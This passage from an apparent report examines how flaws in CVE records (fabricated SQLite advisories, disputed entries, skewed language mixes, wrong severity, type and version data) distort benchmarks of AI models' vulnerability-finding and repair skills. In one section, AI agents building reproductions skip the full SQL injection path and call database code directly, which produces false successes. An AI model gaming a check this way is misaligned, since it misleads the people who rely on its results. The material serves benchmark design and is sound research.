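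|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,135 | 63% |
| Confirmed but not fixed | 54 | 3% |
| Record still withheld | 274 | 15% |
| Too little public information | 161 | 9% |
| No reaction, software apparently abandoned | 101 | 6% |
| Maintainers opposed the CVE | 52 | 3% |
| Report ignored, software still active | 26 | 1% |

In the paper, 34% of the CVEs were unconfirmed or disputed, which does not mean that a third were false. Maintainers opposed only 52, and about 70% of the unconfirmed or disputed cases had no public information to judge by. Many of the withheld records were for recent papers.

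The study judged whether a flaw deserved a CVE by how maintainers reacted, which can mislead in both directions. A maintainer might deny a real flaw to protect the project's reputation. For example, one vendor disputed three CVEs on the grounds that it does not accept flaws that only a logged-in user can exploit, although such a flaw can be serious if anyone can open an account. A maintainer might also fix a harmless bug without disputing whether it deserved a CVE, which the study would count as agreement.

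Authorities of last resort and others that cover third-party code assigned 75 of the 78 CVEs that maintainers ignored or opposed, and authorities that cover their own products assigned the other three. A maker that assigns a CVE has already accepted the flaw, so this result is weaker evidence for the quality of makers' own records than it appears. It is also no evidence about the flaws for which makers chose not to assign a CVE.

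The sample is not typical of CVEs in general, since 38% came from papers on fuzzing. A few papers also had a large effect, including one that claimed 71 CVEs, 37 of them for unsupported projects. An earlier study of fuzzing papers found that maintainers fixed only 43% of the claimed flaws, and Schloegel and colleagues trace much of the difference between the two studies' results to a handful of papers.

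### Invented flaws

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories for flaws with CVEs, many of them in the widely used database SQLite. The security company JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and the remaining one described a real bug with unverified details. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog tested six of the SQLite entries. The team compared each claim with the source code, built the named version and ran the supplied proof of concept with a sanitizer. None of the six triggered a memory error.

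The claims did not match the code either. CVE-2026-51302 described a use after free in a function that did not exist in the named version of SQLite. Another entry cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. These mismatches are strong evidence against the six entries, but Berger says less about how JFrog checked the other 49. JFrog also thinks that an AI system wrote the advisories, but it relied on an AI-text detector, and such tools make mistakes.

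Official databases had still rated several of the invented flaws as critical. Red Hat first gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum severity score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6. On 31 July, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. Coopersmith noted that most authorities that assign CVEs for other people's code work on an "honor system", because they lack the money, software or information to check each report.

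### Effects on an AI test

Tests built from CVEs omit flaws that don't receive one, which leaves several abilities largely untested. A model that reviews a company's private code has to work out what the program is supposed to allow, often with little documentation. Popular open-source projects usually have manuals, public discussions and years of bug reports, all of which the model may have read in training, so its score on them is likely to overstate how well it would do on private code. These tests also measure little of a model's ability to attack a hosted service whose code it has never seen, or to notice that a customer has combined two safe settings in an unsafe way.

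The preference for flaws with a PoC probably raises scores too, because it keeps out flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as those that appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment.

A model that can recognise a silent fix, an ordinary-looking code change that repairs a vulnerability, could attack users who have not yet updated, before any CVE exists. Most reproduction tests do not measure this ability because they give the model a description of the flaw. A test builder could measure it by mixing silent fixes that later received CVEs with ordinary bug fixes and withholding the CVE records from the model. The test builder would need to check the ordinary fixes, because some may repair vulnerabilities that never received a CVE.

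A false entry does more harm when the builder of a test or dataset doesn't run the code. JFrog's invented flaws would be excluded from any test that requires a working PoC. They could still enter a test in which a model rates severity from a description, or a dataset built by comparing software versions. One invented entry named a version of SQLite that supposedly fixed the flaw. A builder who treated every difference between that version and the previous one as part of the fix would label unrelated code as vulnerable.

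Disputed flaws are harder to filter out, because the program often does what the report describes. CVE-2020-28435, for example, concerns a function in a JavaScript library for controlling the video tool ffmpeg. The function passes commands to the operating system without checking them, but Schloegel and colleagues point out that this is its whole purpose. An input that runs a command would pass as a proof of concept, and a detection test would penalise a model for correctly calling the function safe.

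In another case, CVE-2020-20665, the maintainer fixed a memory leak but denied the more serious memory error in the report. A sanitizer could detect the leak before the fix but not after, so a task based on this record would pass an automated check despite listing the wrong flaw type.

Schloegel and colleagues also found single bugs with several CVEs, for instance because two crashing inputs had led to two CVE requests. A builder can catch many of these duplicates by looking for CVEs that share a fix commit. Storing the assigning authority with each task also helps, as does checking for rejected or disputed records before each release of the test. These checks will miss some false entries, because many maintainers don't know they can dispute a CVE.

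## Overrepresented languages, projects and flaw types

Public records contain far more flaws from some kinds of software than from others, and the tests built from them are often even more lopsided. This imbalance can change a score a lot. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical small model spotted 81% of the recorded flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C.

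### Shares of the CVE list

A few numbering authorities assign a large share of all CVEs, and that share can change quickly for each authority. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counted CVEs from the authorities whose totals rose or fell most from January–April 2025 to January–April 2026. The percentages below are shares of all CVEs published in those months, and the 2025 percentages use Epoch AI's total as the denominator.

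| Authority | What it mainly covers | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Open-source packages | 785 (5%) | 4,313 (21%) |
| VulDB | Flaws submitted by its community | 1,419 (9%) | 2,210 (11%) |
| Patchstack | WordPress plugins | 3,219 (20%) | 1,828 (9%) |
| MITRE | Products without their own authority | 1,823 (11%) | 1,293 (6%) |
| Linux | The Linux kernel | 804 (5%) | 1,022 (5%) |
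| VulnCheck | Flaws that no other authority has claimed | 26 (0.2%) | 837 (4%) |
| All authorities | | 15,941 | 20,293 |

GitHub accounts for most of the growth in new CVEs, but many of the CVEs it added are for old flaws. It had published advisories for open-source packages under its own identifiers, without CVEs. It then enlarged the team that handles advisories and began assigning CVEs to the old advisories. Without GitHub, the number of new CVEs would have risen by about 5% instead of 27%.

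This backfilling weakens a common precaution against contamination. Test builders often use only CVEs published after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have read about them. But a backfilled CVE can have a 2026 date even though GitHub published the advisory years earlier. Builders should also check the dates of the advisory and the fix commit.

Plugins for WordPress, a popular website system, account for another large share of the records. Authorities that specialise in WordPress assigned 10,474 CVEs in 2025, or 21.7% of the total, according to the security company Mondoo. Two of them, Patchstack and Wordfence, assigned 5.3 times as many as Microsoft, Google and Apple combined. The Stack notes that major software vendors dominated the ranking of authorities in earlier years.

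WordPress's share of the CVE list has since fallen because the rest of the list more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, although the number of recorded WordPress flaws is higher than ever. WPVulnerability's *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026) counts 12,120 records from January to 21 November 2026, compared with 11,485 for all of 2025. These include flaws from sources other than the CVE list, but even if all of them had CVEs, WordPress would make up only about 12% of the 2026 list, compared with 24% in 2025.

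One numbering authority's policy can greatly affect how many CVEs a project has, as the Linux kernel shows. The kernel's developers became a numbering authority in February 2024 and have since assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that almost any fix can qualify if the bug affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. In July 2026, the developers published 432 CVEs in two days. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that by late August, a surge in AI analysis of the code had pushed the count for each new version close to 2,000.

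Linux had the most CVEs of any vendor in the first half of 2026, about 6.6% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* lists 2,308 for Linux, 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had 495, more than Oracle's 445. A vendor's rank is a poor measure of how insecure its code is, because it also depends on how many people look for flaws and how readily the vendor assigns CVEs.

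An internal problem at one authority can lower the total number of new CVEs. In November 2025, the number was 24% lower than a year earlier. Gooding's *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs* links this partly to an internal migration at Patchstack. Publishing in batches raises the total. On 25 March 2026, authorities published 619 CVEs, including 248 from Patchstack and 116 from Linux. Large vendors also release fixes in batches, and Kovacs's *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU* (2026) describes one update covering 1,209 CVEs. A test that samples only a few weeks of records, as CVE-Bench does, can easily include one such batch.

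Suppose a model solves 80% of the flaws in Patchstack's CVE records and 40% of all others. It would score about 48% on a random sample of CVEs from January to April 2025, but about 44% on a sample from the same months of 2026, because Patchstack's share fell from 20% to 9%. Someone comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that the newer flaws were harder or that the model had memorised the older ones.

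Restricting a test to flaws that attackers have used does not avoid the problem. The number of exploited CVEs rose sharply from 2024. VulnCheck finds that this rise closely follows the growth in exploited WordPress plugin flaws after the authorities that assign CVEs for WordPress began assigning more of them. Attackers may well have used such flaws before, but the count would not have included flaws without a CVE.

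Flaw types are harder to measure than numbering authorities, because the type in a CVE record is sometimes missing, wrong or very broad. Web flaws still seem to be common in the CVE list, given how many WordPress plugin flaws it contains, whereas tests built from crash reports contain almost no web flaws.

### What the tests cover

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) compares eight repair tests, including its own. One measure is how many of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 ranking of web application risks each test covers, and the counts range from one to ten. The table below gives the counts for five of those tests and adds some tests that the comparison left out. PatchEval, Vul4Py and LiveCVEBench are repair tests built from public CVEs. LiveCVEBench comes from *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a team of AI agents to turn CVE records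 into runnable tasks.

| Test | Source of flaws | Size | Languages | Flaw types | OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz | 1,507 flaws, 188 projects | Mostly C and C++ | Mostly memory errors | Not counted |
| CyberGym-E2E | OSS-Fuzz | 920 flaws, 139 projects | C and C++ | Memory errors | 1 |
| BigVul, DiverseVul, PrimeVul | Fix commits | Thousands of functions | C and C++ | Whatever the commits fixed | Not counted |
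| CVE-Bench | Critical CVEs | 40 flaws | Those of open-source web applications | Web flaws | Not counted |
| PatchEval | CVEs | 230 flaws | Python, JavaScript, Go | 39 CWE types | 7 |
| Vul4Py | CVEs | 100 flaws | Python | 60 CWE types | 7 |
| LiveCVEBench | CVEs | 190 flaws, 153 projects | 14, led by PHP (25.9%) and JavaScript (18.0%) | 74 CWE types | 9 |
| HoF-Bench | CVEs found by one company's AI | 95 flaws, 8 projects | C, PHP, JavaScript | 39 CWE types | Not counted |
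| CWE-bench | Flaws its builders inserted | 250 tasks | 8 | 185 CWE types | 10 |

The largest tests in the table are all in C and C++. A test with a thousand tasks gives a precise score, which helps when comparing models, but the precision applies only to that kind of code. Another thousand OSS-Fuzz crashes would reduce the random error without adding any of the missing languages.

The percentages for LiveCVEBench are shares of 294 language labels rather than of the 190 tasks, because many tasks involve more than one language. PHP has 76 labels, so it appears in about 40% of the tasks. C has 25 labels and appears in about 13%.

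Luo and colleagues attribute PHP's lead among the CVEs they sampled to the large number of WordPress plugin flaws in the real records. But their sampling method also favours PHP over C. It scores each CVE on how easy it should be to reproduce in a Linux container. A flaw in Python or Node.js code gets 20 points, one in PHP or WordPress gets 15 to 18, and one in C or C++ gets only 2 to 5. A public proof of concept adds 30 points, while a flaw in a device's firmware loses 50.

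The same method limits how many CVEs of one flaw type or from one repository can enter each monthly sample. These limits are a sensible way to get variety, and LiveCVEBench is much broader than most tests that use real flaws. But the limits deliberately reduce the share of the most common types, so the benchmark's mix is not an estimate of the mix in the CVE list.

Counting OWASP categories has its own bias. The OWASP ranking concerns web applications, and its official list of flaw types leaves out most memory errors, including use after free and out-of-bounds writes. Of the 185 flaw types in CWE-bench, 71 belong to none of the ten categories. A test could cover every known kind of memory error and still get a very low count. The count also ignores how many tasks each category has, so one task can add a category. A low count is a useful warning that a test is narrow, but a test with a high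 count may still be unrepresentative.

Tests also differ in how heavily they rely on a few projects. CyberGym has about eight flaws per project, HoF-Bench about twelve and LiveCVEBench fewer than two. Flaws in the same project often involve the same design and coding habits, so a model that can handle one of them is more likely to handle the others. A test with 95 flaws from eight projects therefore provides less independent evidence than one that draws each flaw from a different project.

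### Why crash detectors favour memory errors

A sanitizer can detect a memory error whatever the program is for. AddressSanitizer, one of the most widely used, tracks which parts of memory the program may use and stops the program if it reads or writes outside them. The same rule works for an image viewer and a mail server, so OSS-Fuzz can apply it to hundreds of projects.

A sanitizer cannot detect a missing permission check. Suppose a shop's website shows an invoice to anyone who types its number into the address bar. The program reads the correct record and returns a valid page, with no memory error. The flaw is that the shop's rules don't allow that visitor to see the invoice. Business logic flaws, such as a single-use voucher that works twice, don't cause a crash either.

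The choice of detector also affects which languages a test contains. A memory sanitizer detects reads and writes outside a block of memory, which C and C++ allow. Python, JavaScript, PHP and Java normally check each access and raise an ordinary error instead, so a memory sanitizer finds much less in them. A test graded with one can therefore consist almost entirely of C and C++.

Benchmarks can also automatically grade flaws that don't crash the program, but they need a separate check for each application or task. CVE-Bench, for example, checks for outcomes such as an attacker logging in as administrator. For LiveCVEBench, AI agents wrote tests that had to fail on the vulnerable program and pass after the repair. Human reviewers then accepted more than 75% of the reproductions, both for access-control flaws and for memory errors. Access-control flaws can therefore be graded automatically,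 and they are missing from crash-based tests because those tests detect only crashes.

Even with custom tests, reproductions of some flaw types pass review more often than those of others. A test for cross-site scripting only has to inspect the page that the server returns, and 69.5% of those reproductions passed review. SQL injection was harder because Luo and colleagues required the attack to go through the whole system, from the website to the database. The agents often gave up on this and called the database code directly, so 37.9% of the SQL injection cases were false successes.

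### How much scores vary by language

HoF-Bench gives the clearest evidence that a test's mix of languages matters. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, built the benchmark from 95 public CVEs that its own system had discovered. The C flaws are in OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server, and the rest are in the web applications pearweb, FOGProject, OpenEMR and WeKan.

Simecek and colleagues tested ten small or inexpensive models, five of them open-weight. For each flaw, a model received one to seven source files, including the vulnerable one, but no description of the flaw. It listed possible flaws, and further rounds of AI review removed weak findings. A larger model then judged whether any remaining finding had the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE.

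Each model had four attempts at each flaw, both with and without an AI-written briefing about the code. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in at least one attempt. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38. The following results are for runs with the briefing.

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
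| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

Differences in the mix of flaw types between languages do not seem to explain this pattern. Authorization and authentication flaws were the only broad group that occurred in all three languages. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each such flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. In a regression, language explained more than twice as much of the variation in difficulty as flaw type did.

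The share of C flaws in a test greatly affects the overall score, and it also affects how far apart the models appear. The models scored from 16% to 62% on C and from 71% to 100% on JavaScript, so a test made mostly of JavaScript flaws would make them look better and more alike.

The exact percentages are not reliable estimates for other code. Eight projects are too few to represent three languages, and WeKan appears to be the only JavaScript project among them. If so, the 81% may reflect WeKan more than JavaScript in general. One company's AI system found all the flaws, so the benchmark leaves out any that the system could not find. The models used a simplified scanner from the same company, which may be particularly good at finding those flaws.

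The task is much easier when a model is given the right files than when it has to search a whole codebase. Scores would also be lower with fewer attempts, since a single attempt found on average only 68% of the flaws that a model found in four. Every task contains a known flaw, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate, and a model that finds most JavaScript flaws might also report many that don't exist.

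### How much scores vary by flaw type

Repair rates also depend heavily on the flaw type. Luo and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, in several agent programs. The agents received a user's bug report and had to fix the software. Averaged over 34 combinations of model and agent program, the rates were:

| Flaw type | Repaired |
|---|---|
| OS command injection (running an attacker's input as a system command) | 46.6% |
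| Access control | 27.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 25.1% |
| Path traversal (opening files outside the permitted folder) | 17.9% |
| Code injection (running an attacker's input as program code) | 10.8% |

The two ends of this range are less certain than they appear from the number of runs. LiveCVEBench has six tasks labelled as OS command injection and twelve as code injection. Running 34 systems on six tasks gives 204 results, but those results cover only six flaws.

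A stronger model's advantage varies by flaw type. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 30.6% of code injection flaws, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired only 4.2%. Their rates on memory errors were much closer, at 41.0% and 32.7%. A buyer comparing these two models would see a much bigger difference on a test dominated by code injection than on one dominated by memory errors. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested newer models and found that the leading agent also varied by class of flaw.

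The mix of flaw types can reverse a comparison. In LiveCVEBench, agents' repair rate was 14.7 percentage points higher for flaws from outside GitHub than for flaws from GitHub projects. But the projects from outside GitHub had unusually many SQL injection flaws, which tend to have standard fixes. When Luo and colleagues compared only SQL injection flaws, the repair rate was 46.1% for GitHub projects and 32.4% for the others. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when similar cases are compared.

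### Language, code size or project maturity

A model may do worse on C because C is harder to analyse, but the C programs in these tests also differ from the other programs in their flaws, size and history, which could explain the gap. If the language itself is the cause, a test builder can correct the test's mix of languages and expect the results to apply to other C code. But if size or history is the cause, a small C tool might be no harder for the model than a small PHP application.

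LiveCVEBench provides some evidence against a large effect of language. Its agents repaired 31.4% of flaws in JavaScript, 30.7% in PHP, 23.6% in Python and 23.4% in C. Luo and colleagues then calculated what each language's rate would be if only flaw type mattered, weighting each type's average repair rate across the benchmark by how common the type was in that language. This gave 28.9%, 29.7%, 21.3% and 23.7%, all within 2.5 points of the actual rates.

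The calculation is less convincing for C because memory errors occur mostly in C and C++. The benchmark's average rate for memory errors is therefore largely the rate for those languages, so the expected and actual rates for C would be close even if the language made repairs harder. Comparing PHP with JavaScript is more informative because they share many kinds of web flaw.

Repair rates for the same flaw type can differ widely between languages. Agents repaired 67.6% of OS command injection flaws in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python. However, the Python figure represents two successes in 34 attempts, which is what one would see if nearly every system had failed a single Python task. The low rate could easily be due to a peculiarity of the task.

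HoF-Bench has a much larger language gap and better evidence that code size matters. The larger the source code, the fewer models found the flaw, with a correlation of −0.47 overall and −0.53 within C alone. The second figure covers only C flaws, so language cannot explain it. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a web flaw is usually in the files the model receives, whereas a C flaw often depends on state built up over many calls elsewhere in the program.

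This may also explain why the gap was smaller in LiveCVEBench, where agents had a bug report to narrow their search, than in HoF-Bench, where a model had to notice the flaw without any hint. The amount of code could matter even more when an agent has to search the whole project. Shi and colleagues report that the median codebase in CyberGym-E2E has 613,227 lines.

Project maturity is another plausible cause. People have reviewed and fuzzed OpenSSL and curl for many years, so most of their easy-to-find flaws are probably gone. The four web applications in HoF-Bench have likely had less scrutiny. All the benchmark's C flaws come from mature infrastructure and all its PHP and JavaScript flaws come from web applications, so it cannot separate the effect of language from that of maturity.

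The flaws in CWE-bench were newly inserted, so years of review had no chance to remove them. The best score on CWE-bench was 75.0% for C and C++, compared with 65.3% for JavaScript and TypeScript and 58.6% for Python. The models and task differ from those in HoF-Bench, so this is not a clean comparison, but C is probably not inherently much harder for AI models. Project size and maturity seem more likely to explain most of HoF-Bench's gap.

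WordPress would allow a more direct test of whether a project's maturity affects how well models perform. Its core has a large team and a dedicated security process, while many plugins have a single developer working in their spare time. Both are written mainly in PHP. For 2026, WPVulnerability lists 84 flaws in the core and 10,925 in plugins, so a researcher could match core flaws with plugin flaws of the same type and similar code size. If models still did much worse on the core, maturity would be the likely reason.

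Until someone runs such a comparison, it makes sense to store more than the language with each task. The number of lines the agent must search, the project's age and whether it takes part in OSS-Fuzz are all easy to record. A company that maintains a small C program nobody has fuzzed could then look at the results for the most similar tasks, instead of assuming that a model will find only 31% of the program's flaws.

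## Missing and wrong information in the records

Storing details such as flaw type and age with each task helps only if those details are correct. Many come from CVE records, which are often incomplete. The numbering authorities, NIST and, since May 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA all add information to these records.

| Field | Who fills it in | What a test uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Numbering authority, CISA or NIST | Choosing tasks |
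| Flaw type | Numbering authority, CISA or NIST | Breaking down and reweighting results |
| Affected versions | Numbering authority or NIST | Choosing the code to give the model |
| Fix link | Numbering authority, with additions from CISA and NIST | Finding the vulnerable and repaired code |
| Dates | CVE Program and NVD | Excluding flaws that the model may have read about in training |
| Description | Numbering authority | Telling the model what to look for |

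### NIST's backlog and its 2026 policy

NIST's analysts generally kept up with new CVEs until February 2024, when the contract for their work lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog grew from about 13,000 CVEs in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 CVEs a month, but NIST never processed more than 5,000.

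Submissions also rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but authorities published about 48,000 that year. The same amount of enrichment would cover less than 40% of the CVEs published in 2026 by early December.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order. Other CVEs still enter the NVD, but NIST schedules them for enrichment only if someone asks and it has the resources. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

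In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. TechInformed reports that NIST also asked which work AI could automate and which needs human review. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

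### Severity scores

Conflicting severity scores are a bigger problem than missing ones. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program included scores in their submissions, and CISA scored flaws that arrived without one. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined 43,997 CVEs that both the NVD and a numbering authority had scored. The two scores differed for 26,931 (61%). VulDB typically disagreed with the NVD on three of the scoring formula's eight inputs, while Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely.

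Scorers disagree partly because they have different information. A software maker may know details it has not published, whereas NIST's analysts see only public material. If a record leaves out something important, the analysts may have to assume the worst case. A filter that keeps flaws with a critical NVD score may therefore favour vaguely described flaws, which also make poor tasks.

Scorers with the same information disagree too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had two of its specialists independently score each of 69 randomly chosen flaws. They agreed on all eight inputs to the score for only eight flaws (12%). NIST's scores are probably more consistent, since its analysts train for several months and NIST says it double-checks every score.

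Different inputs don't always change the severity level. For CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in the container tool runC, the inputs from SUSE, Red Hat and the NVD give scores of 7.5, 7.7 and 8.6, all high. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required administrator rights inside the container, which none of the three organisations had assumed. The analysts' inputs also give a high score, 7.7.

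Zhang and colleagues report that agreement improved after January 2025. The share of numbering authorities that typically differed from the NVD on at least one input fell from 48% to 16%. But this calculation counts a CVE as agreement if the NVD gave no score, and in June 2025 NIST adopted a policy of skipping flaws that someone else had scored. Much of the improvement may simply be due to fewer CVEs having a second score to compare.

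Errors in severity scores could put many non-critical flaws into a "critical only" test. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 CVEs are truly critical. The available scores miss 30% of these and wrongly rate 5% of the other 9,000 as critical. The filter then selects 700 critical flaws and 450 others, so 39% of the test's tasks involve non-critical flaws. The 5% error rate lets in this many because non-critical flaws are nine times as common as critical ones.

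Suppose also that a model can exploit 60% of critical flaws and 40% of the others, which is plausible because critical flaws tend to need few preconditions. It would score about 52%, eight points too low, even if every task worked. Keeping only flaws that two scorers both rate as critical would raise the score to 59% if their mistakes were independent, but would exclude just over half of the critical flaws. But both scorers often read the same vague description, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

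Using severity scores as the correct answers in a test is also risky. Zhang and colleagues retrained a published model that uses a flaw's description to predict the inputs to its severity score. When they tested it on CVEs from the WordPress specialist Wordfence, its accuracy in predicting whether an attack needs a victim's participation was about 40% below the published result. A test that uses severity scores this way partly measures how well a model has learned one organisation's scoring habits.

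### Flaw types

The flaw type in an NVD record is usually defensible but often imprecise. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to check the types of 15,556 open-source CVEs. The system read each flaw's description, advisory and fix, then chose a CWE type. A second model judged any disagreement with the NVD.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| NVD and the system chose the same type | 49.7% |
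| NVD's type was different but defensible | 31.4% |
| NVD was right and the system was wrong | 15.3% |
| The evidence contradicted NVD's type | 3.6% |

The researchers then read the 564 CVEs in the last group and confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of all the CVEs. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the second model missed eight of 50 known errors in an earlier trial.

Many of the errors come from confusing a flaw's cause with its consequence. In CVE-2026-26014, a program could reuse a value that its encryption method requires to be unique, which can let an attacker recover a key. The NVD lists the flaw's type as exposure of sensitive information, which is the consequence. Other errors come from confusing closely related types. The NVD lists CVE-2022-1160, in the text editor Vim, as an out-of-bounds write, but the sanitizer's output shows an out-of-bounds read.

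A wrong vulnerability type doesn't affect the overall score if the model is never shown the type, but it puts the task in the wrong group. One misplaced task hardly changes the success rate in a group of several hundred, but it can change the rate by up to 17 percentage points in a group of six, like the OS command injection tasks in LiveCVEBench.

Overly broad vulnerability types are a more common problem. More than 16% of the labels use CWE entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labeling vulnerabilities, such as "improper input validation". A test builder who groups tasks by these labels will get a large group of tasks whose flaws have little in common.

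Knowing which authority assigned a CVE helps in judging its label. Nong and colleagues found that labels matched exactly for 84% of Wordfence's CVEs but only 46% of GitHub's. Wordfence's higher rate may be due less to greater care than to its focus on WordPress flaws, since common web flaws are easy to label. Across all authorities, 89% of the cross-site scripting labels matched exactly.

These results also bear on NIST's question about automation, because replacing every NVD type with the AI system's choice would have made the data worse. Cases where the system was wrong and the NVD right were about four times as common as the reverse. The system did especially badly on authorization flaws, where it was wrong and the NVD right in 51% of cases. It used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to choose the types, and a stronger one might do better. Nong and colleagues recommend using such a system to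 suggest types and flag likely errors for human analysts.

### Affected versions

CVE records usually name the version that fixed a flaw, but often not the one that introduced it, so NIST's analysts tend to list every earlier version as affected. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of recent C and C++ flaws by hand in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*. In 85% of the NVD records they compared, the affected range started too early, in one case by almost 27 years. NIST confirmed and corrected all 16 errors they reported. *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (2013) had already found errors in 134 entries for Google Chrome, 81% of those it could verify.

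A test builder who uses the oldest version listed as vulnerable may give the model code that doesn't contain the flaw. No proof-of-concept exploit can then succeed, and a detection test will penalise a model for correctly finding nothing.

The version just before the fix is a safer choice, but testing on it can misrepresent how well a model would find newly written flaws. Qi and colleagues tested LineVul, a small detection model trained on code from just before fixes, and it found 64% of flaws in such code but only 3% in the code that first introduced them. The gap was much smaller for the other five models, and two of them did slightly better on the code that introduced the flaws.

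Automatic tools cannot yet reliably list the software versions a flaw affects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, tested 12 tools on 1,128 flaws whose affected versions they had determined by hand. The best tool produced a fully correct list for 45% of the flaws, and combinations of tools did so for less than 60%. Determining the versions by hand took about half an hour per flaw, and the two annotators initially disagreed on 12% of the flaws.

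### Fix links

Most CVE records don't link to the code change that fixed the flaw. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, report that only 6.7% of NVD records have a code repository link that the NVD has marked as a patch. They found fix commits for 11.3% by following other links, checking six more databases and searching GitHub. Many of the remaining flaws are presumably in closed-source products, which have no public fix commits.

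About 14% of the commits identified as fixes were not the right fix. The error rate was about 27% for commits found by searching GitHub, so a builder who uses such searches to enlarge a test should expect more bad tasks.

A correctly linked patch can also be only part of the fix. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) found that 1,646 of 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches link to more than one, with an average of 2.55 patches each. If a builder applies only the first, the patched program may still have the flaw. A correct PoC would then work on both the original and patched versions, and the grader would reject it.

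### Dates

Because fixes usually become public before their CVEs, a model's training data may include a fix even if the CVE is newer than that data. For the Java packages in Maven, Hasan and colleagues found that about 82% of silently fixed flaws and 83% of openly fixed ones already had a fixed release when the NVD disclosed them. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reports a median delay of 599 days between patch and disclosure for a group of CVEs chosen because they were unusually slow.

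The Linux kernel's developers assign a CVE only after a fix exists. Like GitHub, they have also backfilled CVEs for old flaws, and *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) notes that some of these flaws were fixed in 2021.

### Descriptions

Some descriptions are too general to identify a flaw. Zhang and colleagues found 291 groups of Microsoft CVEs with identical descriptions. In 207 of these groups, Microsoft gave the flaws different inputs for their severity scores, which suggests that at least some of the flaws were quite different. An agent that receives only the description cannot know which flaw to reproduce.

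Vulnerability descriptions have become longer. The share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4% after January 2025. Tasks built from older records may therefore be harder because they give the model less information, which could hide the effect of memorised answers when someone compares old tasks with new ones.

### Why complete records are a biased sample

The easiest way to handle missing information is to keep only complete records, but complete records differ from incomplete ones. A project with a security team is more likely to list the affected versions and link to the fix. NIST fills gaps first for flaws that attackers have used and for software it considers important. A flaw in a hobby project is therefore more likely to be excluded.

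Suppose 30% of flaws are in well-resourced projects, where 80% of records are complete, and the other 70% are in projects where 20% of records are complete. Well-resourced projects would then account for 63% of the complete records. A model that finds 40% of the flaws in well-resourced projects and 70% of those elsewhere would score 51% on the complete records, even though it finds 61% of all the flaws. If the model instead did better on well-resourced projects, perhaps because its training data covered them more, the score would be too high.

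The effect of requiring an NVD severity score also depends on when NIST processed a record. The requirement used to exclude mainly records that NIST hadn't reached. Under the 2026 policy, it also excludes many records whose numbering authority did a good job and supplied a score itself.

Selecting only important flaws doesn't make the recorded flaw types more accurate. Nong and colleagues found that the evidence contradicted the recorded type for 3.5% of critical flaws and 3.7% of medium ones. The types were no more accurate for flaws with a published exploit.

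To measure the bias, a builder can complete a random sample of the rejected records by hand and test the model on those too. At the rate Chen and colleagues report, finding the affected versions of 100 flaws would take about 50 hours. This method won't work for records that cannot become tasks at all, such as those for closed-source products, so the builder should report how many there were.

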